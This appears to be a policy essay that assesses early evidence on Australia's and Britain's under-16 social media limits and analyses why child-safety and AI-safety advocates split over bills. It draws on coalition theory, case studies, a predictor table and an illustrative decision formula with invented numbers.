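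Children mostly didn't need to trick platforms to keep their accounts. Of the 357 who still had an account, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location. One parent reported that a facial age check had judged two children, aged 13 and 15, to be over 16.

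*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study in the medical journal *BMJ*, followed 408 adolescents. It compared those just under 16 with those just over, assuming that the law is the main difference between them. It found no clear effect on daily use of social media or time spent on it.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The team designed the study to detect an enormous effect, a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, and only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to count in that comparison. The margin of error was so wide that the study ruled out almost nothing. Across the whole sample, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those 16 and over. The law may have had a modest effect, or the changes may reflect other differences between the age groups.

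Neither study found the benefits supporters had hoped for. In the regulator's survey, children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing did not change. About 65% of the children said the law had made no difference to them, while 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one. Before the law took effect, 44% had expected it to be bad for them. The critics who feared widespread loneliness have therefore also been wrong so far, though a few children described losing touch with friends.

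Supporters can fairly reply that nobody has tested an age limit yet, because the platforms barely applied this one. "Legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one," Amrit Kaur Purba wrote in a commentary on the BMJ study, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's ban youth still use social media daily*. The regulator likewise found that platforms let children retry an age check until they passed and did too little to stop children whose accounts had been closed from opening new ones. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* names Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

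The government announced in June that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million, and investigations were continuing at the end of July, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The platforms may have tried harder since then. Meta (2026) said it had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by June 30, and iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reported a count of 1.5 million by the end of the first year. If Meta counted the same way both times, it removed access to about as many accounts in the second half of the year as in the months up to June.

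### The United Kingdom

Safety advocates were more clearly split in Britain, where charities founded after children's deaths opposed a measure that other bereaved parents were demanding. In January 2026 the NSPCC, a large children's charity, and the Molly Rose Foundation joined dozens of other groups and experts in a statement against a blanket ban. Molly Russell's family set up the foundation after she killed herself at 14. The coroner found that algorithms had shown her self-harm material she had not asked for, so rules on recommendations address what happened to her quite directly.

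The signatories predicted that a ban would create a false sense of safety and that children and the people who threaten them would move elsewhere online. They wanted the government to strengthen and enforce the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that already required platforms to protect children. Esther Ghey, whose 16-year-old daughter Brianna was murdered in 2023, and Ellen Roome, whose son Jools died at 14, supported a ban.

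Days after the statement, the House of Lords voted, against the government's wishes, to add an under-16 ban to a bill on schools and child welfare. The House of Commons rejected that amendment but gave ministers the power to set limits by regulation. The government also ran a public consultation, which it said produced "deeply held, often conflicting, views". In June, *UK under-16 social media ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that charities that had campaigned for action still thought a blanket ban could backfire.

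The government announced a ban anyway on June 15, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). The UK Parliament petition *Do not ban social media for under 16s* had 217,682 signatures when it closed in August, and Parliament scheduled a debate on it for November 2.

On December 8 ministers put the regulations before Parliament. They would raise the minimum age for accounts to 16 from May 26, 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026). The government expects them to cover Discord and Pinterest as well as the largest platforms, but not messaging apps, music services or educational apps. By next May it also intends to introduce a second set of rules, which would:

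- restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on any service that offers them, unless the company can show that its service is safe
- set overnight curfews and turn off autoplay for 16- and 17-year-olds, who could change both settings
- stop companies from offering endless feeds and similar features to people without accounts

Several of these provisions would close gaps that appeared in Australia, where children moved to Pinterest and many kept watching covered platforms without an account. British platforms will also have to use "highly effective" age checks, a stricter standard than Australia's "reasonable steps". Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* quotes the online safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, promising to "go further" than Australia.

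Some evidence suggests that stricter checks work. Visits to pornography sites fell by 30% to 50% after the UK required age checks for them, according to research that Barnes and colleagues cite. But part of that drop probably came from adults who didn't want to prove their age, and some VPN services reported that subscriptions rose by more than 1,000%. A teenager whose friends are all on Snapchat also has a stronger reason to get around a check than someone who can find pornography on another site.

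### A false sense of safety

The critics' first prediction has the most support. Among parents whose children had recently used social media, 23% did not know it before the law, and 33% did not know it three months later. Among parents of children aged 10 to 12, the figure rose from 35% to 49%. A parent who doesn't know that a child is on TikTok can't ask what the child has seen there, and the child may hesitate to report a frightening message on an account the law doesn't allow.

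eSafety offered a less worrying explanation, which is that publicity before the law took effect may have made parents unusually alert for a few weeks. Parents' awareness of their children's gaming, messaging and chatbot use did not change, so they had not simply become less attentive in general. Parents of the younger children also reported fewer arguments about social media. The law may have made family life easier, or some of them may no longer have known that there was anything to argue about.

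The way children kept their accounts adds a risk that the survey did not measure. Some platforms give teenagers extra protection by default, such as Instagram's private accounts, and a 14-year-old who claims to be 18 to get past an age limit loses it. The law has given 13- to 15-year-olds a reason to lie about their age, which children under 13 already had.

### Moving to other services

Children used other services more, but mostly familiar ones. The rise in daily messaging was one of the largest changes in the regulator's survey, but it occurred only among girls. They were using social media as often as before, so they seem to have added messaging without giving up anything else. The first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place in the school year, which may explain part of the rise.

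Three months after the law took effect, Wizz and Yubo, two apps on which teenagers meet strangers, had almost no users in the sample. Critics had feared a move to services like these more than a move to group chats with school friends. Reddit use rose from 6% to 9%, but the law covers Reddit. Children did not turn to AI companions either. In the BMJ study, many more adolescents thought they were spending less time with AI companions than thought they were spending more, and the regulator found no change in how often children used chatbots.

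The danger may still be real. A survey of 803 children can't detect a move by one child in 1,000 to a site run by abusers, and that child might come to more harm than all the others combined. App-store figures don't help much either. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Compliance Update* (2026) warned the minister that downloads show neither a user's age nor whether anyone opens the app. Most children also kept their access to the big platforms, so few have yet had a reason to look elsewhere. Better enforcement would test the prediction more thoroughly.

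### Less pressure to change the services

The critics also thought that a ban would take pressure off companies to protect children, because a company that officially has no users under 16 has little reason to build protections for them, even if hundreds of thousands still use its platform. Australia's government had also promised design rules, including a duty of care, but in June 2026, a year and a half after Parliament passed the age limit, Barnes and colleagues still described its wider reforms as planned. The delay fits the critics' prediction, though governments are often slow, and the rules might have taken as long without a ban.

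The UK is so far a counterexample, since its government is planning design rules alongside the age limit. Critics may deserve some credit for this, because they had spent months arguing that an age limit alone would fail. The British limit may also push companies to redesign their services. It applies to services that show people other users' posts and have either an endless feed or both persuasive features, such as visible likes, and prominent ways to interact. A company that removed those features might fall outside the limit and keep its younger users. Australia's test depends mainly on whether a significant purpose of the service is social interaction, so a safer design would not exempt a platform from the ban.

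None of this can be judged properly before the British design rules exist and companies have responded to them.

### Effects on mental health

It is also too early to say whether age limits improve children's mental health. Even a well-enforced limit would probably take time to work, and the studies so far cover three months in which most children kept their accounts. The largest benefits may go to children who are now too young for social media and never start. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the law may work better for children under eight than for teenagers who already have the habit, and that its full effects may not appear for a decade. Research at the University of New South Wales gives this some support. Gilbert (2026) reports in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, a summary for the university, that the age of first use, parents and schools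 may matter as much as restricting access.

Age limits may have only a small effect on adolescents' mental health. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that broad reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. But an average can hide serious harm to a few adolescents, and the bereaved parents on both sides are trying to prevent that harm.

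Better evidence is coming. The regulator planned further surveys of more children at six, 12 and 24 months, and Barnes and colleagues scheduled a follow-up for December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study that will survey adolescents four times. Australia must also begin an independent review of the law by December 2027. By then British children will have spent about six months under the stricter version.

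## What predicts a split

British parents whose children had died took opposite sides on an age limit, though both sides judged it by whether it would save other children. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied why groups form alliances and why those alliances last. Their research explains less about why allies split over a single bill, but together with the cases it suggests some warning signs.

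### Why allies should hold together

The Advocacy Coalition Framework is the best-known theory of policy alliances. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created it in the 1980s, partly because they were dissatisfied with the textbook picture of policymaking as a series of stages, as they explained in *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework*. It covers everyone who tries to influence one area of policy in one place, including officials, companies, campaigners, scientists and journalists. Nobody can weigh all the evidence on a complicated subject, so these people rely on their beliefs to simplify it.

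The framework ranks beliefs in three tiers. Deep core beliefs are about the world in general, such as whether people should trust markets or governments. Policy core beliefs are about one subject, and *Understanding the Dynamics of More Restrictive Medicines Policy* lists a problem's importance, cause and solutions as examples. Secondary beliefs are about narrower matters, such as a deadline or the size of a fine.

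A coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, list several hypotheses about how coalitions behave. One is that in a major controversy, the same people stay on the same sides for about a decade. Others are that allies largely agree on the policy core and less on secondary matters, and that they give up a secondary belief before they admit a weakness in a core one.

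Suppose two groups believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that companies won't prevent it unless a law makes them. One wants audits every year and the other every two years. According to the framework, either group should accept the other's schedule rather than lose the law. The splits in AI and online safety are hard to reconcile with this. The framework allows for disagreement over details but gives no reason to expect advocates to work to defeat a whole bill because of who could sue under it.

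Defenders of the framework could reply that these matters were more than details. Weible and Nohrstedt count part of a policy as core if it affects the whole subject, and as secondary if it is technical or affects only a portion. A federal override of state AI laws would be core by that test, so a split over it would be unsurprising. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's position is harder to explain, because it broke with most other victims' groups over one section of the TAKE IT DOWN Act and liked the rest. The reply also risks circular reasoning. If researchers call a feature "core" only after allies have split over it, no split can count against the theory. To avoid this, they would have to classify a bill's features before the groups announced their positions.

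A better defense is that the framework describes alliances over decades, and some of these splits lasted months. Observations ten years apart might miss them. Health groups that fought over the tobacco deal of June 1997 signed a joint letter the following February. Common Sense Media and half of the groups that had publicly opposed its chatbot measure were supporting the same bill by July. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, earlier studies of the hypotheses found both stable membership and defections, so the evidence was mixed before AI became an issue.

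### New subjects

Splits may also be more common when an issue is new. *New issues on the agenda* (Ingold, Wiget and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 150 organizations on four issues that had recently entered Swiss politics. Existing policy communities took up fracking and the risks of pesticides, while new communities formed around food waste and antibiotic resistance. The researchers grouped the organizations by their goals and then by the policies they preferred, and compared the two groupings.

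The two groupings overlapped less in the new fields of food waste and antibiotic resistance. So in a new field, a group's goals may be a poor guide to which law it will support. The same thing happened to some extent with pesticides, where organizations that put ecology first disagreed about whether to rely on regulation or a mix of measures. The paper is a draft based on four cases in one country, and contrary to another of its expectations, organizations with similar beliefs did not consistently work together more in the established fields.

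The newness of AI policy can't fully explain why safety advocates disagree about legislation, because tobacco control and child protection were old subjects when their advocates split. But many groups are still working out which kinds of AI law they trust. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its main AI law in May 2026, only two years after passing it.

There is little research on AI policy coalitions themselves. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses language models to play the parties affected by a bill. Each simulated party decides whether the bill would help or harm it, sees what the others think, may lobby them, and then answers again. This could be an easy way to try out predictions. But the final answer must be a plus or a minus, so no simulated party can choose "support if amended", a position many real advocates take.

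### Pressure from sponsors and rivals

A group's lobbyists answer to its members, but they also have to work with legislators. *Interest group competition and coalition formation* tested a model of these pressures with interviews about six issues that Congress took up between 1999 and 2002. Members had limited power over the positions their lobbyists took. Legislators and competing groups had more, and their pressure pushed lobbyists into joint positions that their members did not want.

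If the same is true of safety advocates, a bill's sponsor has a lot of influence over whether a split lasts. The sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act met repeatedly with national LGBTQ groups, and seven of those groups dropped their opposition. But the sponsors also rewrote the bill, so we can't tell from this case whether pressure or better text changed the groups' minds.

Access to policymakers gives some organizations another reason to compromise. *The Logic of Brokerage* argues that groups that want regular access learn to broker between opposing sides, because policymakers want compromises. Matthew Myers in the tobacco talks and Common Sense Media in its deal with OpenAI fit this description. Allies outside the talks may see the broker as a traitor. The Advocacy Coalition Framework uses the term "devil shift" for people's tendency to exaggerate their opponents' power and malice, partly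 because they remember losses better than gains. The activists who printed Myers's face on a "wanted" leaflet seem to have done this to an ally.

Weible and Nohrstedt also list the hypothesis that leaders of groups organized around a cause are less free to change position than leaders of groups organized around material interests. OpenAI went from testifying for Illinois's liability shield to disowning it within weeks, with little apparent harm to itself. An advocacy group that reversed itself that quickly might lose members who joined because of the issue. That could make splits among advocates last longer than disputes among companies.

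### Radical flanks

A group may also think that taking a harder line will help its allies. The more extreme part of a movement, which researchers call its radical flank, may make moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable. Researchers can't easily tell from real movements which effect is more common, because the moderates' success or failure may itself cause a faction to turn radical.

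Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change. In the climate experiment, about 1,650 people read about a fictional group called Climate Action Today. The researchers varied the group's agenda and tactics separately, producing four versions. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

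Everyone then read the same description of a second group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments, organized petitions and demonstrated peacefully. Average support for this moderate group was 73.2 among people who had first read about violent tactics and 69.3 among those who had read about peaceful ones. Willingness to act on its behalf was 53.1 and 48.9, respectively. People who had read about violence also identified more with the moderate group and thought its tactics were less radical. The violent tactics reduced support for Climate Action Today but not for climate policies in general.

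The gain for the moderates was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how much people's answers varied. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have favored the result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. In real life, people may hear about a riot and a petition months apart and remember only that both were about the climate.

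The agenda made no significant difference to any measure of how people saw the moderate group, even though participants rated the one-year deadline as much more radical than the 15-year plan. This is the most useful result for understanding fights over bills, because a group that rejects a bill as too weak usually makes radical demands but uses the same tactics as the moderates, such as writing letters. The experiment gives such a group little reason to think that its demands alone will make the public like its allies more.

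Later research is mixed. In *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read fictional news articles about environmental protests. In a British experiment with 485 people, moderates gained support when the article also described a violent group. In an American experiment with 455 people, the main effect was that the violent group lost support. There is also some evidence from real protests. A researcher who worked on another 2024 study wrote in Big Issue that people who knew about a protest by Just Stop Oil, a disruptive climate group, were more likely to support the moderate Friends of the Earth.

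All of this research measures public opinion, but most of the splits took place in front of legislators and their staff. Legislators may react to a radical group as the public does, or they may decide that a movement that can't agree on a bill isn't worth the trouble. Moderates in these experiments never had to defend a bill that the radicals were trying to defeat. AI safety groups have mostly worked behind the scenes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, so they offer little evidence so far on radical tactics. When OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had reportedly made, the protest groups Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

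### The moratorium that failed 99 to 1

The largest recent alliance of AI safety advocates formed to defeat a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 as a clause in President Trump's budget bill. Few people had noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said she would have voted no if she had known about it.

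Union leaders, left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders, religious conservatives and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon opposed the moratorium once people noticed it, as Woolf reported in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Seventeen Republican governors objected in a joint letter. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI. She realized that the moratorium would undo the law and that her legislature would not meet again for two years.

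Opponents had very different reasons. A list on the Senate Commerce Committee's website quotes the Institute for Family Studies on pornographic deepfakes, the Teamsters union on the treatment of workers, and the National Conference of State Legislatures on the powers of states. Encode, which had sponsored California's SB 1047, also mentioned scams aimed at elderly people. These groups did not have to agree on which AI laws the country needed.

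On June 29, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Ted Cruz, who was leading the push for the moratorium, to limit it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and the use of artists' likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn also thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee. If the deal had held, child-safety groups would have had much less reason to oppose the moratorium, and groups worried about catastrophic risk would have lost some of their strongest allies.

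That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis arguing that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups got it to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly pressed Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal late that day, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Transformer gave AI safety groups a lot of credit for the moratorium's defeat, but called it more a victory for critics of technology companies than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk, and backed out only when she learned that it might also affect children and artists. According to Transformer, a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed.

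Research on lobbying supports part of this. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in five European countries. Coalitions that combined different kinds of interests succeeded more often than uniform ones on issues where many groups lobbied, and less often on issues where few did. By the end of June, the moratorium had drawn many groups. A fight over frontier AI alone might have continued to attract few, leaving less to gain from a broad alliance.

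The moratorium led Leicht to conclude more generally that groups unite more easily against a bill than behind one. The moratorium threatened every group's favorite idea, while a specific proposal helps some causes more than others.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act is close to a test of this, because it paired its override of state laws with new federal rules on catastrophic risk. Roll Call reported that the labor federation AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the override. Americans for Responsible Innovation also opposed it, but Gillian Hadfield supported the draft. The earlier moratorium had offered nothing to her and people with similar priorities.

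### Six predictors

The theories and the cases suggest six conditions that make a split more likely. In principle, someone could check for each of them before the groups announce their positions:

1. The bill takes away protection that a group has already won. If people remember losses better than gains, a new federal duty will not easily make up for a lost state law.
2. The bill's method burdens people whom one of the groups represents or serves.
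3. A company that the bill would regulate helped write it.
4. Some advocates expect the official or agency that would enforce the law to abuse the power or neglect it.
5. Advocates disagree about how soon the harm will come. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within two years should give up more for a law now than someone who expects it in twenty.
6. Advocates disagree about whether a better bill is likely if this one fails.

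Ten organizations, including whistleblower groups, and seven individuals, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, signed Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* in December 2025. They strongly supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but refused to accept it in exchange for an override of state AI laws. They reasoned that a right to report violations is worth little if there are no laws left to violate. They also expected to lose the protection that California's SB 53 gives employees who report catastrophic risks even when nobody has broken a law.

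Outside research on the third point is weaker. *Policy Actors' Perceptions of Conflicts of Interest and Alcohol Industry Engagement* identified two camps in British alcohol policy. One wanted limits on price, availability and marketing, and the other favored voluntary partnerships with the industry. Civil servants and members of parliament were divided between the camps, but the health campaigners were all in the first.

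In the table, "yes" means the condition was clearly present or opponents gave it as a main reason. "Partly" means it was a minor reason or the evidence is mixed, and a dash means it played little or no visible part.

| Bill and main dispute | Takes protection away | Burdens a group's own people | Company helped write it | Distrusted enforcer | Timing of the harm | Hope of a better bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
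| Tobacco deal, 1997: limits on lawsuits | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | – | Yes |
| FOSTA, 2018: liability for sex advertisements | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Washington Privacy Act, 2019–22: no right to sue | – | – | Partly | Partly | – | Yes |
| New York City's hiring law, 2021: audits with no minimum score | – | – | – | Partly | – | Yes |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2022–24: duty of care | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
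| EU child abuse regulation, 2022–26: scanning of private messages | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Age limits in Australia and the UK, 2024–26: no accounts under 16 | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025: 48-hour removal rule | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| California's SB 813, 2025 text: liability shield | Yes | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, 2026: terms agreed with OpenAI | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | – | Yes |
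| Great American AI Act, June 2026: override of state laws | Yes | – | – | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| KIDS Act, 2026: no duty of care | Partly | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| **Coalition held:** moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Coalition held:** California's SB 53, 2025 | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |

Two of the conditions account for nearly all the splits. Opponents feared for the people they served in five cases and hoped for a better bill in seven. Only the age limits involved both conditions, and only SB 813 involved neither. Fear for constituents arose mostly over laws that affect what people can read, post or send, while hope for a better bill arose mostly in disputes over audits, lawsuits or the override of state laws.

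Data may eventually settle some disputes about burdens. Weible and Nohrstedt list the hypothesis that opposing coalitions learn from each other more readily when they have accepted figures to argue about. Australia's surveys will show whether teenagers without accounts lose touch with their friends. But surveys can't show what Congress would have passed in 2027 if it had rejected a bill in 2026, so advocates who split over that question may never agree on who was right.

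Advocates split when a bill took something from one group and offered something to another. Losing protection does not cause a split by itself, since advocates united against the moratorium, which threatened more state laws than any other proposal in the table. The first predictor should therefore be narrowed to say that a split is likely when the losses and gains fall on different advocates.

A company's involvement does not always split safety advocates. Anthropic contributed a draft to SB 53, and its staff wrote all of the federal bill that leaked in October 2026. Advocates largely united behind SB 53 and against the leaked bill. They split over the tobacco deal and the chatbot measure, in which one advocate had negotiated privately with the companies while others were left out. Many advocates may not have known how much Anthropic contributed to SB 53, since Dario Amodei described it in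 detail only in December 2026. They might have reacted differently if they had.

The evidence on timing is the weakest. In most cases the harm was already happening, so nobody disagreed about when it would come. Timing mattered somewhat for the Great American AI Act, because Charlie Bullock worried about a security problem that might be close, while many groups that opposed the draft were more concerned with harms that had already begun. But Bullock opposed the draft too, so urgency did not determine which side a person took.

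The FRONTIER Act could soon provide a test. If its final text sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, as Lori Trahan's November summary indicates, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other critics of overriding state laws should support the bill or stay neutral. If they still oppose it, the loss of state protection was probably not their main objection.

### Limits of the evidence

The table covers twelve splits and two cases in which the coalition held. The splits were included because they happened, so the table can't show how often bills with the same features pass without one. Illinois's audit law, for example, passed the state House unanimously, even though developers choose and pay their own auditors. The scores were also assigned in hindsight, and it is easier to find distrust of an enforcer in a letter when you already know that its signatories opposed the bill.

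A fairer test would take every technology bill in one legislature over several years, score each one before any group took a position, and then see which bills caused splits. California's committee records would be a good place to start, though the researcher would have to collect conditional positions separately.

Public letters are also weak evidence of motive, because signatories give the reasons they think will persuade, which may not be the reasons that moved them. Groups' private positions can differ from their public ones. Leicht advised safety groups that wanted a federal deal to voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight it. He expected groups that negotiated openly to lose standing among their allies if the deal fell apart. If some groups followed his advice, the public record exaggerates the splits.

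Party politics could explain some positions better than any feature of a bill. In the podcast episode *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann, 2025), political scientist Jesse Crosson says interest groups increasingly take positions outside their own fields to support their partisan allies. That may be why some groups with little record on frontier AI signed letters about it. Party politics does not explain why nearly as many Republican as Democratic state legislators asked Congress to drop the June draft's override. A group may also support a bill because it invented the bill's method, as Fathom did with licensed verifiers.

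Funding is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Groups that depend on the same foundation may take the same side, and a group with donors in the technology industry may accept a weaker bill and describe that choice as realistic. To test this, a researcher could compare groups' positions on several bills with their grant records. If funding predicted the sides better than the six conditions did, the reasons given in the letters would explain much less of the split. But many American advocacy groups don't have to name their donors publicly, so the records would be incomplete.

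## Whether opposition led to better law

In seven of the twelve splits, opponents hoped that a better bill would follow if the current one failed. Some of them got one, but that doesn't prove they were right to hold out. A later law can be better in one respect and worse in another, and it might have passed even without their opposition.

### What counts as better

The text of a law is the easiest thing to compare. The 2024 version of the Kids Online Safety Act gives a hostile official far less opportunity to misuse it than the 2022 version. But neither version is in force, so the improvement has not yet protected anyone.

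Enactment is just as easy to check but much rarer than progress in committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A group that measures success by how far its bill has advanced can believe for years that it is succeeding, even if the bill never becomes law.

Enforcement takes longer to judge, and the judgment can change even if the law's text doesn't. Texas's biometric privacy law looked useless in 2021, twelve years after it passed, but in 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion under it.

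Safety advocates care most about whether fewer people get hurt, but governments measure this less than other outcomes. Neither New York City's hiring law nor the TAKE IT DOWN Act produces data that would show whether harm has fallen. The main exception is Australia, which is surveying the same families over two years.

### What would have happened otherwise

Anyone who credits opponents with a better result is making a claim about what would have happened if the opponents had supported the bill. To credit them with a stronger text, we would have to know what the sponsors would have written if nobody had objected. To credit or blame them for whether a law passed, we would have to know whether the legislature would have passed the flawed bill. Their effect on enforcement and harm is even harder to judge, because it depends on how officials would have used a law that doesn't exist and whom it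 would have protected.

The effect of an outside event can easily be mistaken for the effect of opposition, as the midterm elections of November 2026 show. In June, critics of the Great American AI Act asked Congress to leave state laws alone, and Trahan's November summary would let states keep stronger ones. But about two weeks before the summary, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Trahan therefore no longer needed a text that a Republican House would pass.

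Researchers call an event like this a confounder because it could have produced the result by itself. The advocates' letters did not cause the event. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

The opponents may still deserve some credit for the change to the override. The election made the change possible, but the new majority might have left the override alone if nobody had complained about it since June. The opponents are less likely to have stopped the June draft from becoming law before the election. In September Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Those leaders were not bringing AI bills to the floor, whatever safety groups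 thought of the bills. Even if every safety group had backed the draft, Congress would probably have passed nothing by November.

### The argument for opposing a flawed bill

Opposing a bill that would do no good needs no special argument. The case is harder when a bill would help somewhat but has a serious flaw. The argument for opposing such a bill rests on four premises, each open to challenge.

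Opposing a flawed bill makes sense only if the flaw would be hard to repair once the bill is law. If Congress could easily return to the subject next year, it would make sense to take the good parts now. In 2009 the American coalition TheClean.org opposed a climate bill that would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) quotes its fear that the public would see the president's signature as a "win" and that campaigners could not then mobilize people for the further steps they wanted. The objection to this reasoning is that a legislature that finds it hard to amend a law usually also finds it hard to pass a new one. An amendment may take only a sentence, and once the law is in force, an agency with staff and records can show where it is failing.

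Opposing a bill in the hope of a better one also makes sense only if the better one is likely enough to pass. The Senate never voted on the 2009 climate bill, and Congress passed no climate law of similar ambition until 2022. That law relied on subsidies instead of a cap, and Congress repealed many of the subsidies in 2025. TheClean.org did not kill the 2009 bill, which lacked votes in the Senate, but the stronger law it hoped for did not pass for at least 13 years. A successor can also be weaker than the bill that failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan wrote new bills on frontier AI, and none of them required developers to be able to shut a model down. Companies had opposed SB 1047 and safety advocates had mostly backed it, but legislators still drew a lesson from its failure.

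Opposing a flawed bill leads to a better result only if the delay does less harm than the flaw would have. Knapp, whose group had opposed the June draft, wrote in August that every day lost was a threat to humanity itself. People who warn about delay often count all the harm that happens in the meantime, but a flawed law would have prevented only some of it. Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year while Congress argued about tobacco. If the 1997 deal would have prevented one death in 20, each year of delay led to about 20,000 deaths, and if it would have prevented one in 200, about 2,000. Advocates on both sides would have accepted the total death toll but disagreed about the share the deal would have prevented, and nobody had good evidence for either share.

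Finally, many opponents expect to change the text without killing the bill. This works when the sponsors need their support. The sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act wanted LGBTQ groups to stop frightening Democratic senators, so they kept rewriting the bill. The sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act had nearly every vote in Congress, and House committee leaders rejected every amendment. Opposition is riskier when companies are also trying to kill the bill, because legislators may drop a bill that both sides attack, even though the advocates wanted to strengthen it.

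### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together. The numbers that follow are invented and do not estimate the value of any real bill. Let B be the value of a good law and b the value of the flawed one, both compared with current law, which counts as zero. Let p be the chance that a good law passes if the flawed bill fails, q the chance that a legislature later repairs the flawed law into a good one, and w the cost of waiting. An advocate should then oppose the flawed bill when

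pB − w > (1 − q)b + qB

The left side is the value of opposing the flawed law, which is the chance of a good law minus the loss from waiting for it. The right side is the value of accepting the flawed law, which combines its value if nobody repairs it with the value of the good law if somebody does.

Suppose that B is 10, p is 0.3, q is 0.1 and w is 1. Opposing is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 1, or 2. If the flawed bill is a modest improvement, with b equal to 4, accepting is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10, or 4.6, and the advocate should accept. If the bill removes existing protection, with b equal to −2, accepting is worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10, or −0.8, and the advocate should oppose.

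| Situation | Opposing | Accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Modest improvement (b = 4) | 2 | 4.6 |
| Bill removes existing protection (b = −2) | 2 | −0.8 |
| Modest improvement, and a friendly election raises p to 0.7 and q to 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Modest improvement, and the election raises p to 0.7 but leaves q at 0.1 | 6 | 4.6 |

Opposing a bill that offers a modest improvement makes sense only if the chance of a good law later is above 56%, but if the bill leaves people worse off, a chance of just over 2% is enough. The argument between Bullock and the Out of Control blog over the words "specifically regulating" mattered so much because they disagreed about how many state laws the June draft would override, and so about whether b was positive or negative. Leicht's case for a deal was mostly about p, which he thought would fall after the midterms.

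The last two rows of the table show the effect of an election. A friendly new majority makes a better bill more likely, but it could also repair a flawed law, so it would help people who accepted the flawed bill as well as those who held out. The benefit of holding out therefore depends on how much harder it is to repair a law than to pass a new one. If an election helps with both almost equally, holding out gains little.

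The formula also assumes that opposition kills the bill, but many groups oppose a bill to get it changed. Suppose the sponsors might offer an amended version worth 7. Accepting that version is worth 7.3 once the same small chance of later repair is included. If the bill dies unless the sponsors amend it, an advocate who could have had the modest bill should hold out only if there is at least about a 50% chance that the sponsors will give way. An advocate who can drop the objection at the last minute risks much less, because the worst result is the original bill. But sponsors who expect the advocate to back down have no reason to amend it.

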